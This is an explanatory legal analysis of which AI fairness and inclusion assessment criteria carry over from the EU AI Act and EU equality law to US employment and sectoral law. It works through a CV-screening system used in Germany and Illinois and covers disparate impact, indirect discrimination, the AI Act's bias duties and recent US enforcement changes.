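# Which AI fairness and inclusion criteria carry over between the EU AI Act and US sectoral law

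## What a fairness criterion is made of, and how EU and US law approach discrimination

An assessment tool for responsible AI is a checklist, question bank or test suite that an organisation uses to judge whether an AI system meets a set of criteria. Such tools typically cover fairness and inclusion, usually in short items that hardly anyone would dispute. Problems arise when an organisation uses the tool under different laws, because each item rests on assumptions about which groups the law protects, what data an organisation may hold about them and what it may do about a disparity. Those assumptions differ between the European Union and the United States, and between sectors and states within the United States.

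The running example is a system that screens CVs and ranks applicants for jobs in Germany and Illinois. One vendor supplies the same model to employers in both places, and its compliance staff want to know how much of their European assessment tool they can use for American customers.

### The five parts of a criterion

The criterion "outcomes do not differ unfairly between demographic groups" could appear in almost any tool, but nobody can test a CV screener against it as written. In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar requirement, that a loan system treat applicants fairly whatever their "financial background". Fair treatment there might mean equal approval rates or equal false positive rates. Financial background might include income, employment history or place of residence, any of which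 can act as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Ramadan and colleagues want a requirement to state whom it protects, which characteristics a decision-maker should not use, which attributes are justifiable even if their use produces a disparity, and which notion of fairness applies.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which a practitioner picks a metric, computes it on a test set and compares the result with a fixed threshold. Someone also has to obtain the data, and someone has to decide what happens after a bad result. A criterion that auditors can use therefore has five parts: the groups it covers, the measure, the pass mark, the data needed, and the response to a failure. Any of these parts can apply in one jurisdiction but not in another.

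A fairness criterion first needs a list of the demographic groups it compares. In US employment law, the list starts with *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces and which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Separate federal statutes cover age and disability. In the EU, *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), the main directive on equal treatment at work, covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, while other directives cover ethnic origin and sex. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list that includes property, language and political opinion. If the vendor copied its groups from the Charter, it would compare rich and poor applicants in Illinois, even though Title VII gives no one a claim based on wealth.

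Lists of protected characteristics also have gaps. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) opens with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm used nationality as a risk factor, with ruinous results for at least 35,000 parents. Directive 2000/78/EC expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. An applicant in Germany whom a screener marked down for holding a foreign passport would have to base the claim on another ground, such as ethnic origin.

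The measure is just as open, because "outcomes" could mean the share of each group that the system puts forward or the share of suitable candidates in each group that it wrongly rejects. The first fits the US employment law approach to the effects of a selection practice. The directive does not prescribe a statistic. Its recitals leave the assessment of the facts to national courts and permit statistical evidence as one means of proof.

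Many tools take their pass mark from the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The directive's text contains no equivalent. A German court may find the ratio informative, but a ratio above four-fifths does not give the employer a safe harbour there.

The biggest day-to-day difference between a European tool and an American one is in the data they can use. Comparing ethnic groups requires knowing or estimating applicants' ethnic origin, and EU data protection law restricts the use of this information, which it calls special category data. Recital 70 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) describes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Ramadan and colleagues call the combination of a duty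 to look for bias and a restriction on the data needed to find it a "legal conundrum". The United States has no general federal data protection statute, so the same comparison may be easier to run in Illinois.

Tool writers seem to think least about the response to a failure, though it can do the most damage. A tool might require the vendor to lower the cut-off score for any group that falls short. Section 703(l) of Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Even if a court decided that a screener's score was not a "test", a separate cut-off by race would still treat applicants differently on a protected ground. The directive allows EU member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantage, so whether the lower cut-off is lawful in Germany depends on how German law has used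 that option.

This breakdown has not yet covered the word "unfairly" in the item. In both legal systems, some differences between groups are lawful because the employer has a good enough reason for the rule behind them. Judging that reason is part of the response, because missing the pass mark opens an inquiry into reasons. A tool that treats a missed pass mark as the verdict skips the inquiry that decides most cases.

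### Five outcomes of a transfer

Transfer here means applying a criterion written for one jurisdiction or sector in another. It has five possible outcomes, which the table below illustrates with criteria the vendor might take from Germany to Illinois.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applies unchanged | All five parts hold in the new place | The system gives no applicant a lower score because of sex or ethnic origin |
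| Applies with changed settings | The comparison still makes sense, but some part needs a new value | Compare the share of each group that reaches the interview stage, with the US list of groups and a US pass mark |
| Useful only as internal evidence | No legal duty in the new place turns on the result, though it helps the organisation find or explain a problem | Check how well the training data represents each group |
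| Does not apply | The criterion has no object in the new place | Check the AI Act's conditions for special category data, for a version that handles only applicants in Illinois |
| Unlawful to apply as written | Following the criterion would break the law of the new place | Lower the cut-off score for any racial group whose selection rate falls short |

The last row includes the words "as written" because the vendor can often remove the response that causes the problem, keep the comparison that precedes it, and so move the criterion up to the second row. Splitting an item into parts before judging it therefore helps. Taken whole, the example in the last row seems impossible to carry over, even though four of its parts need only new settings.

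### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two concepts of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected ground. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. An employer that sets its CV screener to reject women is engaging in disparate treatment. Rejecting everyone with a gap in their employment history may be disparate impact, if the rule excludes far more women than men and has little to do with the job.

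The second concept entered employment law through the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power ran a steam station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965, the company kept its Black workers in the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the four whites-only departments. In 1965 it dropped that policy and began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On the day the Act took effect, it also began requiring new hires in every department except Labor to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension.

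The rules applied equally to everyone but had very unequal effects. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates passed a battery that included the same two tests, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

The Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose and therefore no violation. The Supreme Court reversed, although it let the finding about purpose stand and noted that Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back for high school training. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII also reaches practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer who relies on such a practice must show that it relates to the job. Duke Power had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance, and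 white employees hired before the diploma rule were doing satisfactory work and earning promotions without diplomas.

In the same judgment, the Court did not forbid tests on which groups score differently. It described discriminatory preference "for any group, minority or majority" as exactly what Congress had outlawed. On this reasoning, an employer must drop or justify an unnecessary barrier but has no duty to produce equal results.

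For two decades the doctrine rested on case law. The U.S. Supreme Court weakened it in 1989 in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, holding that the employer need only produce evidence of a business justification, while the burden of persuading the court stayed with the employees. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. According to the EEOC's archived copy, one purpose of the Act was to codify "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had used them in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*.

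Under the amended Title VII, the complaining party must first demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. The statute defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, which undoes *Wards Cove* on that point. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court described this as an available practice that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

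At the first step, the complaining party normally has to tie the disparity to each practice it challenges. But where the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A ranking model that learned its weights from thousands of past CVs could plausibly qualify, since even its developers may struggle to say which input excluded which applicant. These provisions remain in the statute, although the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on June 9, 2026 that the established disparate-impact reading of Title VII exceeds federal power under the Constitution.

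### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law has a similar pair. Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person in a comparable situation. The EU's equality directives define it in essentially the same terms, according to O'Cinneide's *Key Concepts in EU Discrimination Legislation*. It also covers people whom the discriminator assigns to the wrong group, according to training slides from the Academy of European Law (ERA). For example, a woman with a Turkish surname from marriage could complain of direct discrimination if a screener lowered her score because of the name.

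Direct discrimination in EU law corresponds only loosely to disparate treatment in US law. US courts describe disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, but direct discrimination requires no intentional wrongdoing, as Meding (2025) stresses in *It's complicated*. A tool that sorts its findings into "deliberate" and "accidental" therefore draws a distinction that matters much more in Illinois than in Germany. Age complicates the comparison further, because Directive 2000/78/EC lets member states permit openly different treatment by age where a legitimate aim, such as employment policy, justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary.

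Indirect discrimination is the EU counterpart of disparate impact. The directive defines it as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that "would put" people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others. A practice is exempt if the employer can justify it objectively, by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim and is both a suitable and a necessary way to achieve it. The words "would put" cover likely disadvantage, so the definition is useful to anyone testing a system before launch. The necessity requirement also partly overlaps with the less discriminatory alternative in US law, because an employer who had an equally effective but less discriminatory method available will find it hard to show that the method it used was necessary.

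Most complaints about algorithms are likely to concern indirect discrimination. Few developers use ethnic origin or sex as a variable in a model. Deman explains that most systems instead use neutral data that correlates with such characteristics, which makes direct discrimination hard to establish. But the law of indirect discrimination gives developers few precise requirements to program. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022) places it closer to an open-ended standard than to a rule. The directives also set only minimum protections, which member states may exceed, so an item that the vendor has checked against "EU law" still needs a check against German law.

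### Product rules before sale, and claims after a decision

EU and US discrimination law use concepts similar enough that a lawyer trained in one system can follow an argument in the other. The systems differ mainly in how they apply and enforce those concepts.

The AI Act is horizontal regulation, meaning one law that covers a technology across many sectors. It follows the EU's general model for marketing products, so most of its duties fall on the provider (the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) before the system reaches a customer. The deployer, the party that uses the system professionally, also has duties. Recital 57 classes recruitment and selection systems as high-risk, so the Act's detailed requirements apply to the CV screener, though Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 2026 postponed the dates for high-risk systems.

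The Act does not contain a new test of discrimination. Recital 67 presents data quality as a way to keep a system from becoming a source of "discrimination prohibited by Union law", but those prohibitions are set out in other laws. Recital 9 describes the Act as complementary to existing law on non-discrimination and employment, and leaves the rights and remedies under that law fully in force. Deman, in a careful student working paper, concludes that the Act regulates bias, a technical matter, while the legal assessment of discrimination stays with the equality directives. Meding likewise classes the Act as primarily product safety law. He adds that the Commission's original drafts had no explicit provisions on individual rights and that rules on discrimination entered the text during the legislative process, which helps to explain this focus.

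The German half of the example therefore involves two separate inquiries. A market surveillance authority may examine whether the vendor met its duties as a provider. A rejected applicant may also sue the employer under equality law, and the vendor's paperwork does not decide that case, even if it is complete.

The United States has a sectoral framework, with separate laws and regulators for employment, credit, housing and health. For the Illinois half, the main federal law is Title VII, which applies to employers with fifteen or more employees, employment agencies and unions. Enforcement begins with a charge that one of these "has engaged in an unlawful employment practice" (section 706, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's copy of Title VII), so it comes after the alleged conduct. Title VII does not require a vendor to show a regulator that a screener is sound before selling it, although some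 states and cities have added duties that apply before or during use.

A European tool usually mixes items from equality law with items from the AI Act's product rules. The equality-law items, such as comparing how a selection rule affects women and men, have a US counterpart and mostly need new settings. The product-rule items, on technical documentation or the governance of training data, have no counterpart in Title VII. In Illinois they tend to become internal evidence or drop out, though state law can change this.

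### "Fairness" in computer science and in law

Much of the vocabulary in assessment tools comes from neither EU nor US law. In computer science, fairness is usually a measurable property of a model's outputs, such as equal rates of favourable predictions or equal error rates across groups. Meding notes that "fairness" in this sense is not a specific legal term and that its nearest legal counterpart is non-discrimination. The word can have a different meaning in EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires fair processing of personal data, which Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues explain as processing that is not unduly detrimental, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned, though they consider the limits of even that notion undefined. The AI Act does not define "bias". Meding and Deman both use the European Commission's 2021 definition, which describes bias as systematic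 errors that create "unfair outcomes" and so leaves open what counts as unfair.

A fairness metric and a legal test can disagree in both directions. A job-related skills test on which one group does worse will fail a metric that requires equal selection rates, but may be lawful under *Griggs*. Conversely, Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel and the selection rates come out equal. The model then passes the metric even though it has treated individual applicants differently because of their group, which the law of disparate treatment and direct discrimination is meant to prevent.

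A tool cannot satisfy every fairness metric at once, since some of them are mathematically incompatible. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a US system that scores the risk of reoffending. According to Ramadan and colleagues, journalists at ProPublica showed in 2016 that it violated equality of error rates, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied predictive parity and equal accuracy. Both sides relied on recognised definitions of fairness. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks whichever metric the system happens to pass. A court looks for a protected ground, a comparison and a reason for the difference, and it treats the statistic as evidence about those things rather than choosing among definitions as such a developer does.

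## Checking what the EU AI Act covers and what it asks about bias

A European assessment tool contains some items only because the AI Act requires them. The vendor's staff need to know what the Act requires of the screener in Germany before they can decide what to do with those items in Illinois. They check, in order, whether the Act applies to the system, whether it classes the use as high-risk, whether an exemption applies, and whether the company is a provider or a deployer. If the Act doesn't apply to the system, they can skip the other steps. The text to use is the version amended in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it with the additions and deletions marked.

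### Whether the Act reaches the system

Article 2 covers providers who put AI systems on the Union market, wherever they are based, and deployers in the Union. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if someone uses the system's output in the Union. An American vendor that sells its screener to a manufacturer in Munich is therefore a provider under the Act. If the manufacturer's parent company in Chicago instead runs the screener on its own servers and emails the ranking to Munich, nothing has gone on sale in the Union, but the Act still covers the parent company because the manufacturer uses the ranking there.

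The applicant's address seems to matter less. If an employer in Chicago ranks a Berlin resident for a job in Chicago, and only its Chicago recruiters act on the ranking, then on any natural reading nobody uses the output in the Union. If a recruiter in Munich worked from the same ranking, the case would be harder, because the Act does not define what counts as using an output in the Union.

The Act excludes research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so this exclusion would not cover a pilot on a German employer's real applicants. An open-source licence does not exempt a high-risk system. To count as an AI system under the Act, software must infer how to generate its output. A fixed rule that a recruiter writes by hand, such as "reject anyone without a driving licence", probably does not meet that definition, but equality law still applies to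 it in full.

### Whether the use is high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. The product route covers AI that is a product under the EU legislation listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Diagnostic software in a medical device is a typical case.

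Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product route. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where product legislation already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15 of the Act in those cases. Those articles include the duties on bias in data, so the list of items for a maker of medical AI will probably change again.

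The CV screener falls under the other route to high-risk status, Annex III, which lists sensitive uses by field and covers recruitment and selection in point 4(a). In a set of worked examples, the European Commission classes a tool that scores CVs and produces a "top 5" as high-risk even where recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. The Commission also classes targeted job advertising and automated background checks as high-risk. A program that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements falls outside point 4(a), as does one that helps candidates tailor their own CVs.

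Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover, if they pose no significant risk. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that none of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, which includes automated processing of personal data to predict someone's performance at work. A screening tool that scores applicants on their likely job performance fits that definition, so it can't be exempt under Article 6(3).

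Simpler products are harder to classify. The European Commission would exempt software that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search, but not a sourcing tool that builds a shortlist from criteria such as years of experience and technical skills. Yet a recruiter who searches the database using the same criteria ends up with much the same list. The difference seems to be whether the recruiter or the software does the filtering, so a database that sorts its search results by "best match" would probably not be exempt. The basis for the exemption is also unclear, because the Commission describes the database as a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) about preparatory work.

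A system's "intended purpose" under the Act includes what the provider promises in its sales and promotional material, so a manual that calls the product a filing system would not settle the matter if a brochure offers "the five best candidates". A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration entry but kept the duty to register.

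The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission guidelines containing these examples are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The firm still expects national authorities to follow the Commission's reading.

### Provider or deployer

In the running example, the vendor is the provider and the German employer is the deployer, but these roles can change. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

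The last of these is easy to do by accident. An HR department that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs may have become the provider of a recruitment system, with duties concerning training data it has never seen. The Omnibus then requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one, so chatbot developers have an obvious reason to say this in their terms.

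### What providers must do about bias

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The article covers discrimination through the phrase "fundamental rights", which Meding says the Council added to it in 2022.

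Under the central duty, in Article 10(2)(f), the provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that Union law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g) then requires appropriate measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" any biases the provider finds. The Omnibus left both points as they stood in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), but moved the permission to use special category data for this work into a new Article 4a.

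For the screener, the training data might be several years of CVs, each labelled with whether the applicant got an interview. An examination could show that few of the CVs for engineering jobs came from women, and that recruiters invited women less often than men with similar records. Adding more women's CVs would address the shortage, but the model would still learn the recruiters' preferences from the labels.

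Article 10(3) also requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Under Article 10(4) the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose requires.

This affects vendors with customers on two continents. Many German applicants list a vocational apprenticeship where an American CV would show a college degree, and a model trained on applications from Illinois could treat the apprenticeship as a missing qualification. A model trained on applications for office work may also be unsuitable for warehouse jobs, even if both sets of applicants live in Germany. If the provider uses no trained model, the data duties in Article 10 apply only to its testing data.

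The provider must report the results in two documents. The technical file under Article 11 and Annex IV, which the provider keeps for the authorities, must describe the metrics used to measure accuracy and "potentially discriminatory impacts". It must also give the system's accuracy for specific groups within its intended population. Article 13 requires the instructions for the deployer to state, where appropriate, how the system performs for such groups.

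Neither provision lists the groups. A vendor's instructions could report figures for apprentices and managers but not for women and men, though the vendor would struggle to defend that choice in the technical file, which must cover discriminatory impacts. Small and mid-sized companies may complete the technical file using a simplified form that the Commission must supply.

Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. For example, if a hiring screener ranks an applicant highly, recruiters are more likely to interview that person, and a screener that learns from interviews will then learn from its own earlier ranking. A vendor that freezes the model and ships a retrained version every six months is probably outside the literal wording. It would still have to examine each new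 training set under Article 10(2)(f), which singles out data in which earlier outputs influence later inputs.

### What deployers must do about bias

The employer has fewer duties. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. A screener's input is mostly what applicants submit, so the employer controls little beyond the application form and the job description.

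Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they might suffer. The deployer must also describe who will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

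The duty in Article 27(1) applies to bodies governed by public law, private entities that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. This is wider than Meding's description, which limits the duty to public parties.

The manufacturer in Munich therefore needs no such assessment for its screener, but the city of Munich would. A private hospital that uses the same product to hire nurses probably would too, since the Act's recitals count health care among public services. A bank must assess its credit-scoring model, but that duty does not extend to the screener it uses to hire tellers. Under the Omnibus, a deployer that has already covered part of the assessment in a data protection impact assessment can refer to that document or copy from it.

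### Why the Act names no metric

None of these articles names a fairness metric or sets a pass mark. One reason is that EU product law states requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet. The other is that Article 10(2)(f) refers to EU equality law, which sets no numerical threshold either. A minimum ratio of selection rates in the Act would have created a second test of discrimination alongside the equality directives, and the two tests would sometimes have given different results.

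Article 9(8) of the Act does require the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. This offers some protection against the fairness hacking that Meding warns of, since a provider cannot properly run ten tests and then declare the one it passed to be the relevant one. It offers less protection against a provider that picks an easy metric at the start.

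Meding reads the bias provisions narrowly. He thinks research on fairness metrics inspired Article 10(2)(g), but most of that research deals with a model's outputs, while the article covers input data. The usual metrics therefore don't apply to it directly, and methods for finding and reducing bias in input data are less developed. He also doubts that the general transparency rule in Article 13(1) obliges anyone to use fairness metrics. Standards committees will have to supply the methods within the limits of the Act, and Meding cites a warning that fairness standards may create a false sense of safety.

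A tool should reflect this uncertainty. An item that reads "selection rates meet the AI Act's 80% threshold" is wrong because the Act has no such threshold. The vendor could instead ask whether the provider set its metrics and thresholds before testing and can explain why they suit recruitment in Germany.

### How the Act fits with equality law

According to Meding, the Act mainly regulates the data that goes into a high-risk system. He suggests that courts could treat the Act as *lex specialis*, a specific law that takes precedence over general law on the matters it covers. General equality law would still apply to what the Act does not cover, chiefly the outputs of systems that do not keep learning.

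Suppose a vendor has balanced the training data for its hiring model, corrected the labels and documented everything, but the model gives heavy weight to uninterrupted employment. Suppose also that a German employer using the model interviews 30% of the men who apply and 18% of the women. On a strict reading of Article 10, the vendor may have complied. The employer could still face a claim of indirect discrimination, and it would have to justify the weight on uninterrupted employment without much help from the vendor's data report.

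Meding identifies several gaps of this sort. The Act concentrates on data and tends to leave out bias that comes from design choices, such as the weighting in this example. It does not deal consistently with direct, indirect and intersectional discrimination, the last of which arises only where characteristics such as sex and age combine. Under the Act, a provider has to judge in advance whether a bias in the data is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, which may be impossible for a large model whose individual outputs nobody can predict. The provider also often does not know the exact setting in which a customer will use the system, so its tests may miss the bias.

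He probably separates input from output too sharply. The technical file must cover potentially discriminatory impacts, which nobody can measure without looking at the system's outputs. Measuring performance by group for the instructions also requires looking at outputs. That information comes under a more specific paragraph of Article 13 than the one he relies on for his doubts about metrics. A provider that examined only its data would have trouble completing either document.

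The gap for deployers is more serious. No article expressly requires a private employer to compare the men and women on its actual shortlists. The new Article 4a allows deployers to use special category data to look for bias, but it explicitly creates no obligation to do so.

A vendor that takes the suggestion about *lex specialis* too literally also runs a risk. A specific law displaces a general one only where both cover the same matter, and a duty to examine data differs from a ban on discriminating against applicants. Meding himself considers the relationship between the two unresolved and expects the Court of Justice to rule on it.

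Article 77 gives public bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination access to documentation under the Act where they need it for their work. Since the Omnibus, they have to request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body investigating the 30% and 18% in the example could use this access to get the vendor's own figures on discriminatory impacts. Article 77 does not give rejected applicants the same access.

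### What applies now and what starts later

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers every provider and deployer duty on bias described above, from Article 9 to Article 27. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union blame late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

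If the vendor lawfully puts its screener on the Union market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The vendor thus has a reason to launch early and change little, even though the product may need correcting. It is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change in design, and this may be the most important open question in the timetable for a model that the vendor updates twice a year.

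Other parts of the Act already apply. Most of the prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition in workplaces and the use of biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics among the prohibited practices. A video interview module that reads candidates' moods from their faces is therefore already a problem. A bias test that guesses each applicant's race from their CV photo could be one too, although the Act exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired image datasets. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus softened this duty. The postponement does not relieve employers of their duties under equality law, which predates the Act.

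Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that the extra time Brussels has gained will solve much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, which is nearly the opposite of Meding's worry that it leaves outputs largely unregulated.

The amended text supports her point about the substance of the bias duties. The Omnibus does not define bias, name a metric or specify which groups a provider must report on. Standards could still fill in some of this before December 2027, and if they do, the delay will have been more useful than she allows. But the standards committees had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

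### Which bias duties transfer to Illinois

The Act clearly covers the German version of the screener. Recruitment is a high-risk use, profiling rules out the exemption, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The Act imposes no duties for a version that only employers in Illinois buy and use. The table compares each European item with Title VII, before considering any Illinois law.

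| Duty under the AI Act | Outcome in Illinois | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks to fundamental rights (Article 9) | Useful only as internal evidence | Title VII requires no risk file, but the exercise can reveal a barrier before an applicant does |
| Examine data for bias (Article 10(2)(f)) | Useful only as internal evidence | Title VII liability does not turn on the training data; replace the reference to Union law with US law |
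| Mitigate bias in data (Article 10(2)(g)) | Useful only as internal evidence | Check each measure against US law before using it |
| Use data that fits the setting (Article 10(4)) | Useful only as internal evidence | Repeat the check with Illinois applicants and jobs, since the German result does not carry over |
| Report performance by group (Articles 11 and 13) | Applies with changed settings | Use the US list of groups and add selection rates, on which a disparate-impact claim may rest |
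| Control feedback loops (Article 15(4)) | Useful only as internal evidence | Drop the item if the model does not keep learning |
| Check the employer's input data (Article 26) | Useful only as internal evidence | Apply it to the application form and job description |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Does not apply | A private manufacturer would not need it in Germany either |

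Every duty in the table can lawfully be applied as written, because the Act lets the provider choose the corrective measures. The risk under Title VII comes from the vendor's own tool, if its version of Article 10(2)(g) includes an instruction for staff to adjust scores by ethnic group.

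## Checking which US federal rules apply, sector by sector

Federal agencies began to withdraw from disparate impact in 2025 and 2026, which made it harder to say how much selection rates matter to an American employer. Some of their steps changed regulations, while others changed only which cases an agency will bring, and the announcements often leave unclear which kind of change was made.

Nearly every European tool contains some version of "test for unintended disparity", but the legal basis for that test in the US now depends on the sector. Suppose the vendor sells its CV screener to employers in Illinois and also sells scoring models to lenders, landlords and hospitals. For each customer, the vendor's staff need to know what the statute provides, how the Supreme Court has read it, what the agency's regulation adds, and what the agency will enforce. An agency can change its enforcement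 priorities overnight. Changing a regulation usually takes a published proposal and a comment period, and a court can set the result aside. Only Congress can amend the statute. The staff also need to know who besides the agency can sue, since a private plaintiff does not need the agency's support.

The type of decision determines the relevant sector, whatever the customer's business. A hospital that uses the screener to hire nurses is making employment decisions, so the rules on clinical software do not apply to that use.

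### Executive Order 14281

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", on 23 April 2025. The federal housing department quotes it in a proposed rule (HUD, 2026). The order makes it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. It directs agencies to review the regulations that impose such liability and to give low priority to enforcing them.

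The order's stated objection is that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. This overstates the doctrine, at least in employment, where an employer can defend a disparity by justifying the practice behind it. The Justice Department later developed a better objection, that employers may quietly balance their numbers by race to avoid claims.

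The order directs federal agencies but does not amend a statute, bind a court or take away anyone's right to sue. Its practical effect therefore depends on how much each statute relies on agencies for enforcement.

### Employment: the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

Disparate impact has a firmer basis in employment than in any other sector, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether those provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. On 9 June, the Office concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are not.

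The Office argues that nearly every hiring requirement has a worse effect on some protected group, so if a disparity alone can make an employer liable, the employer has a reason to make decisions by race until the disparity disappears. The government may not discriminate by race itself, and in the Office's view it may not pressure private employers into doing so either. The Office's main example is *Ricci*. White candidates had done better on New Haven's promotion exam for firefighters, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII.

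The Office does not call the statute itself invalid. It treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent and sets three limits to keep it to that role. The earlier example of a screener that rewards uninterrupted employment illustrates these limits. In that example, 30% of the men who apply get interviews, compared with 18% of the women. Suppose the employer is now in Illinois and a rejected woman sues.

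The Office first lowers the standard for business necessity, so an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Office also presumes that ordinary requirements, such as background checks and aptitude tests, are job related. This employer could reply that steady employment suggests reliability, and it might not have to prove that the weighting predicts anything.

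The next limit is causation. The applicant must show that the weighting itself produced the gap, rather than outside factors or another of the employer's practices. She must also plead facts that support this when she files, before she can examine the model.

Finally, the plaintiff must prove that another practice would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, taking cost into account. She fails if the cost or effectiveness of her alternative is "reasonably debatable".

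For machine learning, this last requirement may matter most. A vendor can retrain a model without one variable and measure the result. Suppose dropping the employment-gap variable changes the interview rates to 28% and 24% and makes the model very slightly worse at predicting job performance. The applicant has a good case if the alternative only has to serve the employer's legitimate needs. But if it must perform as well as the original model, she will probably lose, and so will most people who challenge a model tuned for accuracy.

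### How well the opinion fits the statute

A recent Supreme Court decision, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), gives the Office some support. The Court held that section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended to reach discriminatory results, imposes liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court could read Title VII the same way, in which case the Office's opinion would have predicted the law correctly.

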